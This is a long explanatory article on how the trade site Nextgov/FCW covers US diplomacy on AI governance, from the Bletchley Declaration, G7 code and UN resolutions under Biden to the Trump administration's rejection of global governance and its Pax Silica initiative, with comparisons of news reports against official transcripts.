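# Nextgov/FCW's reporting on the United States in international AI governance

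## Nextgov/FCW and the kinds of international agreement it reports on

Nextgov/FCW is a trade news site that covers technology in the US federal government. Its readers work mainly in federal agencies and the companies that sell to them, and it regularly covers cybersecurity, procurement and the modernization of government computer systems. It also reports on American diplomacy over artificial intelligence (AI). Since late 2023, governments have produced international summit declarations, a code of conduct for companies, United Nations resolutions and one treaty on AI. The Biden administration helped write many of these texts. The Trump administration, in office since January 2025, opposes global governance of AI and promotes exports of American technology instead.

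These texts vary widely in legal force. A headline about the United States "joining" an AI agreement may refer to a promise that no court could enforce or, much more rarely, to a step towards binding law.

### History and ownership

The site combines two older titles. FCW, originally Federal Computer Week, started as a print weekly in 1987, and Nextgov followed in 2008. They competed directly until 2021, according to *Combining FCW and Nextgov*, a note to readers from the two editors and a company executive (Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider, 2023). The rivalry ended when Nextgov's owner, the Washington company GovExec, bought FCW's parent unit from 1105 Media, a purchase it announced on 31 August 2021 (GovExec, 2021). For a while GovExec ran both, with Nextgov covering emerging technology and FCW covering procurement and policy. In May 2023 the editors announced the merger, saying that dividing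 the market served neither "our readers or our customers".

GovExec belonged to Atlantic Media until March 2020, when the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners and the media executive Peter Goldstone took a controlling stake, according to GovExec's *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020). A business directory entry, Private Equity Info's *GovExec*, still lists Growth Catalyst Partners as the owner. GovExec's other news titles include Government Executive, Defense One, Washington Technology and Route Fifty, which covers state and local government.

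In November 2024, GovExec put one editor, Jessie Bur, in charge of both Nextgov/FCW and Route Fifty after merging their newsrooms (GovExec, 2024). The company said it was responding to reader demand for more state and local coverage. Roush (2024) reported in *NextGov, Route Fifty tap Bur as executive editor* that the company had also laid off an undisclosed number of staff.

### Readers and revenue

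GovExec publishes audience figures only for the whole company. On its website, it says it engages more than 4 million "government decision-makers" and describes itself as a platform for companies serving the public sector. The second description better explains its business, in which companies pay to reach officials who buy technology and the journalism attracts those officials.

In its 2023 editorial calendars, a sales document from just before the merger, GovExec offered sponsors of Nextgov and FCW e-books at least 150 "leads", or contact details of possible customers. A similar package at GCN, a sister title, was priced at $15,000. The calendars also list FCW magazine's planned "spotlights" on particular agencies and mark several as sold, including the State Department's. A sale shows that a sponsor wanted space beside the article, but not that the sponsor had any say in the text. In early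 2025, GovExec (2025) was selling sponsorship of breaking-news alerts, including Nextgov/FCW's, at half price.

Webcasts work similarly. A 2026 webcast on AI agents featured Erik Peterson, who runs the State Department's internal chatbot, and Stephen Wallace, a chief technology officer at the network security company F5. F5 and Carahsoft, a reseller of technology to government, sponsored the written version, Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. To get it, readers must fill in a form with their employer, agency, civil service grade and job function. The State Department is therefore both a subject of the site's reporting and a draw for its paid events.

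If the site's business model affects this coverage, it probably affects which stories the site chooses. A site with this audience has more reason to cover a new federal testing program than a dispute between foreign ministries. The business model is weak evidence that advertisers shape what the site reports about treaties, because a seller of network equipment has little at stake in them.

### Reporters and syndication

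Several Nextgov/FCW reporters covered AI policy in the second half of 2026. Alexandra Kelley wrote in July about an evaluation platform at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. David DiMolfetta covers intelligence and security, including in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Edward Graham reported on the Transportation Department's use of AI to screen grant applicants. Grace Dille followed Congress, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) appeared two days after the midterm elections. Jory Heckman and DiMolfetta co-wrote a State Department story in October.

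Many of these stories also run on the company's other sites. Kelley's article appeared on Defense One on 27 July as *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). That page's code gives a Nextgov address as the "canonical" one, the standard way for a publisher to mark which of several copies is the original. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) is marked the same way.

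The same story can run under different headlines at different GovExec outlets. On 20 October 2026, Nextgov published *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Fourteen minutes later, Defense One published the same story as *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). A reader who finds both in a search could easily mistake them for reports from two newsrooms that confirm each other. To check the story, a reader needs an official document or an outlet that GovExec does not own.

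### Why a federal trade title covers diplomacy

Agencies that the site already covers conduct most of America's diplomacy on AI. The State Department negotiates, the Commerce Department supplies the technical staff, and the White House sets the policy. All three were represented in the delegation to the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as the delegation's leader, and includes an under secretary from State and another from Commerce. Five months later, the American speaker at a UN meeting in Geneva was Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues,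 2026).

Officials of these departments are also the site's usual sources. For example, *State plans to lead by example in tech diplomacy politics* covers a Senate hearing during the Biden years. Nathaniel Fick, then the ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, told senators that in geopolitical competition "tech is increasingly the game". He said AI diplomacy aimed to lead with American values, strengthen ties with allies, and limit authoritarian states' influence over how the technology develops. Matthew Graviss, the State Department's chief data and AI officer, described how data analysis had helped American negotiators anticipate other countries' policy decisions.

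The article quotes only people who work for the State Department, so it is a good record of what the department wanted senators to hear but a poor source for other governments' views of it. It also makes a small error in placing the hearing before "Senate Foreign Affairs". The Senate's committee is called Foreign Relations, and Foreign Affairs is the House's.

The October 2026 story is based on an internal State Department cable. According to DiMolfetta and Heckman, the cable extended President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. Treaty texts, as legal language, presumably keep the older term.

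### Five kinds of agreement

A summit declaration is a joint statement that governments issue at the end of a meeting. The best-known example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time). Such declarations are politically but not legally binding, so a government that later ignores one faces at most embarrassment. A government that dislikes the text can also decline to sign, as the United States did in Paris in February 2025.

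Some declarations do lead to organized work. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 60 countries to discuss a declaration on military uses of AI that 54 states had endorsed. The declaration contains ten measures of responsible conduct, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) notes that the endorsing states planned three working groups to follow up on them. The Trump administration also uses declarations. Its Pax Silica initiative, on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, started in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration that had 24 signatories by the following summer. The two administrations disagree much more about what such texts should contain than about whether to issue them.

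In a voluntary code of conduct, companies make the promises. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published one for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Governments wrote the code, but developers choose whether to adopt it, and no regulator enforces it. The main pressure comes from publicity, through a framework under which companies report on their own practices. A government cannot really violate a code addressed to companies, but it can stop promoting it. G7 officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but as Tanner and colleagues point out, the texts that G7 leaders adopted a month later at Évian in France did not mention the process.

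UN General Assembly resolutions have the widest reach because all 193 member states have a vote. The Assembly can only make recommendations to those states, so a government can disregard its advice on AI without breaking a legal obligation, even if it voted for the resolution. Within the UN itself, however, the Assembly can set up bodies and call meetings. Resolution 79/325 created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. A state that objects can send a junior official or stay away, but the meeting still goes ahead. The Dialogue's mandate is limited, though, and participants in a Brookings discussion noted that it has authority to convene only once more.

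Of the five kinds of agreement, only a treaty creates obligations under international law. The example here is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. It binds the states (and the EU) that ratify it, once enough of them have done so. The convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give it effect, with stronger measures where harm is more likely or more severe. These duties cover public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. Each party must also address risks from the rest of the private sector, but can choose how. Norway, for instance, has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's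 *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

A party that ignored all this would breach international law, but the practical consequences would be mild. The convention's follow-up mechanism is a Conference of the Parties, where members can press one another to comply, and the convention sets up no court or system of fines.

Technical networks link government bodies rather than governments as a whole. In November 2024 the Commerce and State Departments brought together government AI testing bodies from several countries in San Francisco to start the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch, the members announced a joint mission statement, a joint statement on risk assessment and the results of their first shared testing exercise. They have no legal obligations to each other. A member that loses interest can stop sharing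 methods and stop taking part, but it would then lose the other members' results, and they would lose its expertise. Because the network's purpose is common testing, losing a member with a large technical staff could do more damage than a breach of a declaration.

### Signature and ratification

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. Its government first signs the treaty, signaling support for the text and an intention to consider joining. The state then ratifies the treaty, accepting it as binding. Between the two steps, customary international law requires only that a signatory avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join.

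In the United States, the president or a representative signs a treaty, and Article II of the Constitution then requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The president sends the text to the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee examines it, and the full chamber votes on a resolution of advice and consent. News stories often describe this vote as ratification, but it gives the president permission to ratify, and the president may still decide not to. A treaty can wait in committee for years without a vote. Presidents conclude some binding international agreements without submitting them to the Senate as treaties, on their own constitutional authority or under an existing law.

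The United States signed the AI convention on 5 September 2024 but has not ratified it, so the convention does not bind it. The convention is not yet in force, so it does not bind anyone else either. It enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU.

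Declarations, codes and networks never go to the Senate. This makes them quick to join, which suited an administration that wanted results within months of the first summit. It also lets a new president drop them without anyone's approval.

### Events from November 2023 to late 2026

For the meetings of summer 2026, the dates below follow Tanner and colleagues.

- November 2023: The United States, 27 other countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration, and the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
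- 19–20 March 2024: The State Department hosts the first meeting of states endorsing the declaration on military AI.
- 21 March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts an American-drafted resolution on AI without a vote.
- 17 May 2024: The Council of Europe adopts the AI convention.
- 21 May 2024: The United States joins nine other countries and the EU in a declaration at the AI summit in Seoul.
- 5 September 2024: The United States signs the AI convention in Vilnius, one of ten first signatories that Eunews (2024) lists.
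- November 2024: The institute network meets for the first time, in San Francisco.
- February 2025: The United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the Paris statement.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- December 2025: The State Department launches Pax Silica.
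- February 2026: Kratsios calls at the India summit for a firm rejection of global AI governance.
- 15 May 2026: The EU becomes the first party to ratify the AI convention.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs an order creating a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models before release.
- 15–17 June 2026: G7 leaders meet at Évian, with AI executives at a working lunch.
- 25–26 June 2026: The United States and 34 other countries sign a joint statement on AI at the second Pax Silica summit.
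- 6–7 July 2026: The UN Global Dialogue holds its first session, in Geneva.
- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal.
- Late September 2026: The White House announces a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with AI companies.
- 20 October 2026: DiMolfetta and Heckman report the State Department's cable on the new terminology.

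## The Biden administration's case for shared rules: Bletchley, the G7 and the UN

The Biden administration believed that if the United States did not help write international norms for AI, its rivals would. Its officials planned to secure promises from American developers first, then agree on common principles with close allies and take those to a wider group of countries. They also thought a government could protect the public without slowing its AI industry. Vice President Kamala Harris called that supposed trade-off a "false choice" in a speech in London on 1 November 2023 (American Presidency Project, 2023).

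Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world,’* (2024) covers a Foreign Policy magazine event at which Seth Center, then the State Department's deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology, said officials had thought "geometrically" about expanding a domestic strategy abroad. He cited the G7's agreement on the misuse of AI as an example and confirmed that the United States was taking part in work on a UN resolution. Center also wanted to talk to China, despite sanctions and political tension, because Chinese companies were building powerful systems. He accepted that countries would still pass different laws, so the administration was seeking a common framework rather than a single set of rules. The Trump administration opposes even a common framework if it means working through international governing bodies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global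 AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026).

### The Senate hearing of November 2023

Nathaniel Fick defended the policy before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 November 2023, alongside his State Department colleague Matthew Graviss. Readers can check three news reports of the 81-minute hearing against the official transcript, the committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024).

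Nextgov/FCW reported the hearing as a statement of State Department policy and described Fick's strategy as having three pillars. The pillars on allies and authoritarian states match the transcript, but "values-first" only loosely summarizes Fick's opening principle that the United States needed an "affirmative vision" of technology. He mainly meant promoting AI's benefits, and his examples were aid programs, including $15 million to apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

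Nextgov/FCW also quoted Fick's remark that it is sometimes important to "simply run faster than your competitor", presenting it as a general point about innovation. In the transcript, he is answering Benjamin Cardin, the committee's Democratic chairman, who had asked what would deter states that wanted to violate international protocols. Fick cited speed, export controls on the most advanced chips, and a broad coalition behind shared norms. He did not expect adversaries to comply with the norms, but he thought the coalition would leave violators outside an accepted framework and give the United States the moral authority to call them out.

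Nextgov/FCW's article describes what the department was doing abroad and in its own offices, and how large a role it expected companies to play. It leaves out Cardin's question, the export controls and the committee's doubts that the department's approach would work.

The site also misquoted Graviss. In its version, data analysis gave American officials "real-time monitoring" of other nations' potential policy decisions, which sounds like intelligence gathering. In the transcript, the phrase is "real-time modeling", done by a data scientist in the American delegation to the 2022 UN climate conference. According to Graviss's written statement, this work modeled how other countries' proposals would affect the environment. The analysts were not predicting what governments would decide.

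*State Department officials say they're trying to set the tone globally*, from FedScoop, which also covers federal technology, opened with the senators' doubts. It explained the export controls and quoted Cardin's warning that Congress might have to act on its own. But it made a worse mistake with Fick's words, quoting him as saying that America's greatest source of strength was "maintaining our reputation", where the transcript has "maintaining our innovative advantage". The transcript's version fits his next remark, which was about running faster. FedScoop's readers would have understood the dispute well but thought Fick was relying on America's reputation when he meant its technical lead.

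The transcript is itself lightly edited (it spells out the speakers' contractions), so small differences between it and the news reports prove little, but these two change the meaning.

The Washington Times (2023) led with Fick's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Fick had told James Risch, the committee's senior Republican, that controlling access to AI was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible". If an isolated and impoverished North Korea could build nuclear weapons under sanctions, he said, developing advanced software would be a lot easier. The paper also quoted Risch asking whether anyone thought China or Russia would follow voluntary norms against their own interests. It gave readers the best reason to doubt the administration's plan, from the administration's own witness, but little about the plan itself. It also reported that Fick favored sanctions where they could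 shape global norms, although he had listed sanctions and norms as separate tools.

Fick repeatedly brought up the G7's code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration, both about two weeks old, but none of the three outlets mentioned them. He told Senator Todd Young that the next step was to make these texts converge with Biden's new executive order on AI and the European Union's planned AI Act into a comprehensive framework. He preferred to use existing organizations rather than create a new club of "techno democracies" with its own secretariat and meetings.

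By "convergence", the administration meant shared rules that resembled its own rather than Europe's. Fick told the committee that events had already overtaken the EU's draft, which predated ChatGPT, and that the draft would hinder police cooperation and deter people from starting AI businesses in Europe. He was pressing European ministers on this and was pleased that Britain was "leaning very strongly toward our model".

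The administration was not entirely united either. The US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, had recently stopped supporting rules on the free flow of data in talks at the World Trade Organization. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Fick whether anyone had consulted him, and Fick replied that he had read about the decision in the press. Van Hollen thought such reversals damaged US credibility on AI as well. His concern was reasonable, since Fick was asking other countries to trust American leadership on digital rules.

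### The G7 code

The policy worked most smoothly in the G7. The group started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency, according to the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024). On 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order, G7 leaders issued their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). They singled out generative AI and foundation models, which are large systems that developers can adapt to many tasks.

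The G7 leaders had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Under one of the principles, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's development, before and after release, according to Hunton's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct*.

Much of the G7 code came from Washington. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Fick told senators that these covered safety (keeping models from giving the most dangerous answers), security (protecting the models themselves) and trust (helping people recognize AI-generated content). In written answers after the hearing, he described the code's eleven points as "directly inspired by" those commitments. The deal between the White House and the seven companies became a G7 text in about three months. Because of this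 origin, the code probably added little to what those companies had already promised.

To widen support for the G7's principles and code, Japan's prime minister announced a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions in May 2024. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* notes that most of them belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mainly rich democracies. The Hiroshima process therefore gained few supporters beyond the United States' usual partners.

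### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

Britain's AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023, included China. It focused on frontier AI, which some scientists feared could threaten humanity's existence. The 28 countries that backed the Bletchley Declaration agreed to work together to contain potentially "catastrophic" risks from AI, according to Newsday's *UK summit aims to tackle thorny issues around cutting edge AI risks* (2023).

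Cardin later asked Fick in writing whether China should have been at the summit, given its use of facial recognition against Uyghurs and Tibetans. Fick answered that the British hosts had decided whom to invite, but he defended China's attendance. China had endorsed a text that explicitly mentions human rights and transparency, which he thought brought international norms closer to American interests. He gave no example of China changing its behavior, but he was writing only two weeks after the summit, too soon to expect one. In another answer he wrote that China's AI regulations reflected a wish to align the output of AI systems with "core socialist values".

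The United States argued for a broader idea of safety than the summit's. On the opening day, Harris spoke at the American embassy in London to an audience that included company leaders, academics and civil society groups (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She said governments had to look beyond "existential" fears about cyberattacks and bioweapons to the "full spectrum" of risks, including bias, discrimination and disinformation, according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’*. In a background note for reporters, a White House official put this first among the speech's goals and stressed that some of these harms were already happening.

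Washington Technology, a GovExec title, covered the speech as a domestic story. *On the heels of Biden's executive order, agencies get White House directive* (2023) focused on draft guidance for federal agencies on using AI, which Harris announced the same day. It also reported her appeal to Congress for legislation that would strengthen AI safety "without stifling innovation". For readers who sell technology to agencies, the draft guidance mattered more than a declaration that placed no duties on them.

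The guidance was one of several measures in the White House's *Fact Sheet Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). Another was the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department (2023) set up under NIST's leadership. The institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to evaluate new risks. The department also told it to work with similar institutes in allied countries, beginning with Britain's. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, attended the summit with Harris.

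### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States then took its approach to the UN General Assembly. On 14 March 2024, it and dozens of early supporters, including India, Japan and Kenya, publicly backed the US draft resolution in the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). China was not among them, but less than a week later it had agreed to co-sponsor the resolution.

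The Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March without a vote. Its stated purpose was to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would speed up progress on the UN's development goals, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note in an American Society of International Law publication. The Assembly encouraged countries to safeguard human rights, protect personal data and monitor AI for risks. Lederer (2024) reported 123 co-sponsors in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence*.

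A day before the adoption, a senior administration official briefed reporters on condition of anonymity. *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024), published by Defense One, another GovExec site, relied on that briefing and quoted only the official. It emphasized the resolution's human rights language and its resemblance to Biden's executive order and, like the official, called the resolution "historic". It also reported that the UN had "voted" to adopt the text, but no country had asked for a vote, which was one of the most notable facts about the adoption.

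FedScoop was on the same call and reported more detail from it in *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*. The official said that American negotiators had tried to put the executive order's definitions of trustworthiness and reliability in a form that other countries could accept. The talks lasted more than three months and produced thousands of edits. The official also said that the administration had made a "purposeful choice" to leave out military uses of AI in pursuit of consensus. That large omission helps explain how the United States, China, Russia and Cuba could all support the same text.

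Administration officials saw the resolution as the product of earlier agreements. One of them traced it from the companies' commitments through the G7 and Bletchley to the UN, according to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024). Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, hoped the resolution would complement the UN's coming negotiations on a "global digital compact", UN News (2024) reported.

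In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution urging wealthy countries to close the gap in AI with poorer ones, and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fick had warned senators about this approach months earlier, writing that China appealed to other governments by promising "access to AI technologies" for development and that even a vague promise could attract support. Opposing the resolution would still have been awkward for the United States, which had just asked many of those governments to back its own.

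### Texts without enforcement

No government can enforce any of these texts. In *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence*, Alper (2024) described the American resolution as the latest in a series of government initiatives, "few of which carry teeth". The security news site Dark Reading similarly reported in *UN Adopts Resolution for 'Secure, Trustworthy' AI* that countries were signaling support for secure AI without necessarily committing to it. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* was harsher about Bletchley, noting that the summit ended without plans for a framework for sharing safety research, though several participants, including China's representative, had called for one.

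At the Senate hearing, Robert Menendez asked how anyone would enforce an agreement with China to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Fick said this was "exactly the right" question and referred him to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

Fick generally defended voluntary promises as a quick first step that does not hold companies back. Cardin asked in writing whether the Hiroshima process would lead to anything more enforceable, and Fick answered that binding rules could come from domestic law, which might then inform international discussions. He conceded that the lack of a comprehensive American data protection law was a "key challenge" when the United States asked other countries for commitments. Congress passed neither that law nor a comprehensive AI law before Biden left office.

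One result supporters of the texts can still point to is a common vocabulary. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" went from the title of Biden's executive order into the UN resolution, where Dark Reading counted it 24 times in eight pages. Shared terms make it easier for governments to compare their rules and for companies to work in several countries. But governments that use the same terms may still judge the same AI system differently, as the United States and China plainly would on political speech.

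The testing bodies are the more substantial result. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed to jointly develop tests for the most advanced models, share information and exchange staff, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. At the signing, Raimondo called the agreement the "culmination" of a commitment she had made at Bletchley (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*).

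The Declaration deserves only part of the credit. The Biden administration created the American institute on its own, and two close allies could have worked together without 26 other countries. The summit did give them an occasion to make public promises, and they kept this one. American testing also continued under the next president. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

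## The Trump administration's case against global AI governance: Paris and after

The Trump administration agrees with its predecessor that the United States is competing with China over how the world uses AI, but it favors different means. In its view, global rules would slow down the leading companies, most of them American, and give rival governments a say in how those companies operate. It expects to gain more influence by selling American chips, models and data centers, because countries that rely on American technology will tend to adopt American standards. When it wants agreements, it prefers to choose its partners.

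The White House set out much of this case in July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan. The plan says that work in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 has too often led to burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells the State and Commerce departments to argue inside these bodies for approaches that favor innovation and counter authoritarian influence, and does not tell American officials to leave them. Officials have usually been blunter in their speeches.

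### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance first made the case to foreign leaders on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France and India co-chaired. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", the theme of the Bletchley summit. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: making American AI the global "gold standard", avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and making sure its growth benefits workers.

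The first was partly a sales pitch. Vance invited other countries to develop AI with American firms, and said that building power plants and chip factories would win the future, while "hand-wringing about safety" would not (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned them against working with "hostile foreign adversaries", a warning that Stancy (2025) put near the top of *'Deregulatory flavor'*, a report for Fox News. Vance argued that authoritarian governments subsidize cheap technology to get inside the buyer's information systems. He gave surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples, so he almost certainly meant China.

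Vance made two arguments about regulation. The first was that too much of it, too early, could cripple a young industry. *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), published by the Associated Press, led with this argument. The second was that restrictions "unfairly benefit incumbents". Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and small competitors often cannot, so Vance thought governments should be suspicious when a dominant firm asks for safety rules. He applied both arguments to the EU's laws on online content and data protection, and said America would not accept foreign governments' growing pressure on its technology companies.

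The other two priorities were that American AI would not become a tool of censorship and that it would make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

Vance said that trust between countries required "international regulatory regimes" that help people create AI technology and do not strangle it, so he did not reject international rules altogether. His case against heavy regulation also does little to explain why the United States would refuse a voluntary declaration, which imposes no compliance costs on anyone. A stronger reason would be that voluntary texts tend to become the starting point for binding ones, as Biden's officials had openly hoped theirs would.

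### The Paris statement

The summit's declaration was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. About 60 countries and organizations signed it, including France, India, China, Japan, Canada and the EU.

The statement set out six priorities but imposed no duties on developers. Its signatories wanted to widen access to AI to narrow digital divides, and to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They favored innovation but wanted to avoid concentrating the market in a few companies. They also wanted AI to be good for jobs and sustainable for the planet, and called for more coordination on international governance. They announced an incubator for AI projects in the public interest and discussed the technology's energy use.

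Some of this wording, such as "safe, secure and trustworthy", was the Biden administration's own. Much of the rest was unwelcome to the new administration, particularly the passages on inclusion, sustainability, market concentration and governance.

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of it, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following Washington. The Trump administration published no comparable explanation, and Vance did not discuss the statement in his speech, so observers had to infer the American reasons from his general case against regulation.

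So far as one can tell, Britain wanted the text to include more detail on governance and more about security risks, while the Trump administration wanted less governance. Britain's complaint was closer to that of some safety advocates, who thought the summit had neglected the dangers of advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

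### Nextgov/FCW's account of Paris

Nextgov/FCW's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) focuses on Vance's speech and what the new administration wanted from AI policy. It quotes him at length and emphasizes lighter regulation, the contrast with the EU's AI Act and the place of American workers. It does not mention the Paris statement, which most American allies supported, or the American refusal to sign it.

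The article quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who said that earlier summits had been "pessimistic and foreboding" and that the United States "wanted no part of those efforts". In context, he was talking about the summits' tone and recommendations. His commentary for the institute, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, calls Vance's speech a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation.

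Nextgov/FCW's list of Vance's four "pillars" also differs from the one by the law firm Mintz. It replaces American technology as the gold standard with working with allies on technology and standards, which makes the policy sound more like a partnership of equals than it was. It also lists "mitigating human worker displacement" instead of a "pro-worker growth path", although Vance's point was that AI need not displace workers.

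For balance, the article quotes Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology. She objected that employers, lenders and governments already use AI to decide who gets jobs, loans and services, and that people need basic safeguards against its mistakes. The site calls both commentators "industry analysts", but neither is one. They disagree about domestic regulation, and nobody in the article speaks for a foreign government or discusses what the United States might lose by staying out of a joint text.

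Other outlets treated the speech more as a matter of foreign policy. CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) stressed competition with China. In GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, Nover (2025) wrote that Vance had put innovation above both regulation and "international accords".

### New York and New Delhi

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a UN Security Council debate on AI that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI. He argued that nations should stay independent and that statesmen should cooperate without a global bureaucracy. This went further than Vance, who had asked for some kinds of international regime.

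President Trump had taken a different tone a day earlier, when he proposed to the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. The two positions are compatible if the administration objects to international control of AI but not to international uses of it. Still, for every country to trust the verification system, countries would need to agree on rules for its AI.

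In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Such a panel assesses evidence and cannot regulate, so the vote shows how broadly the administration defined global governance.

A week later Kratsios repeated the rejection at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said that a focus on risks gave officials an excuse for bureaucracy and central control, and he offered the other governments help with adopting AI instead. According to the White House's account of the summit, the offer included export packages that could include partner countries' own companies, and a "Tech Corps" of American volunteers. In answer to governments worried about depending on foreign technology, he argued that real AI sovereignty meant owning and using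 the best technology available, which he took to be American.

Yet the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with China, Britain and other countries, more than 80 in all. The declaration promotes wide access to AI and its use for economic growth, and relies on voluntary initiatives. It closely resembles the rejected Paris text, since both are nonbinding and call for trustworthy AI. The United States probably accepted India's text because it gave more space to spreading the technology, and because an administration that had come to New Delhi to sell AI had little reason to offend the host. India joined Pax Silica, the American supply chain initiative, during the same summit.

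Nextgov/FCW reported that American officials in 2026 opposed global AI standards but were willing to coordinate on "real-world harms". "No global governance" therefore left room for joint work on particular problems, provided that no international body was in charge of it.

### Pax Silica and the Geneva dialogue

The administration tried to build its alternative in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, at the second Pax Silica summit. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for the initiative, promoted "innovation sovereignty". European politicians often use "sovereignty" to mean depending less on American technology companies. Helberg, like Kratsios in India, wanted governments to see sovereignty as compatible with buying from those companies.

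The 35 countries behind the summit's Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership agreed on a "pro-growth" approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Ten partners also joined Pax Silica itself: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU. The EU could join without changing any of its laws, which Vance had used as his main example of bad regulation sixteen months earlier.

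The State Department then offered modest funding, inviting bids on 1 July for up to three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The winners would build a system to verify where shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and to speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The system would be useful for administering trade, but it does not address how anyone should test or use AI models.

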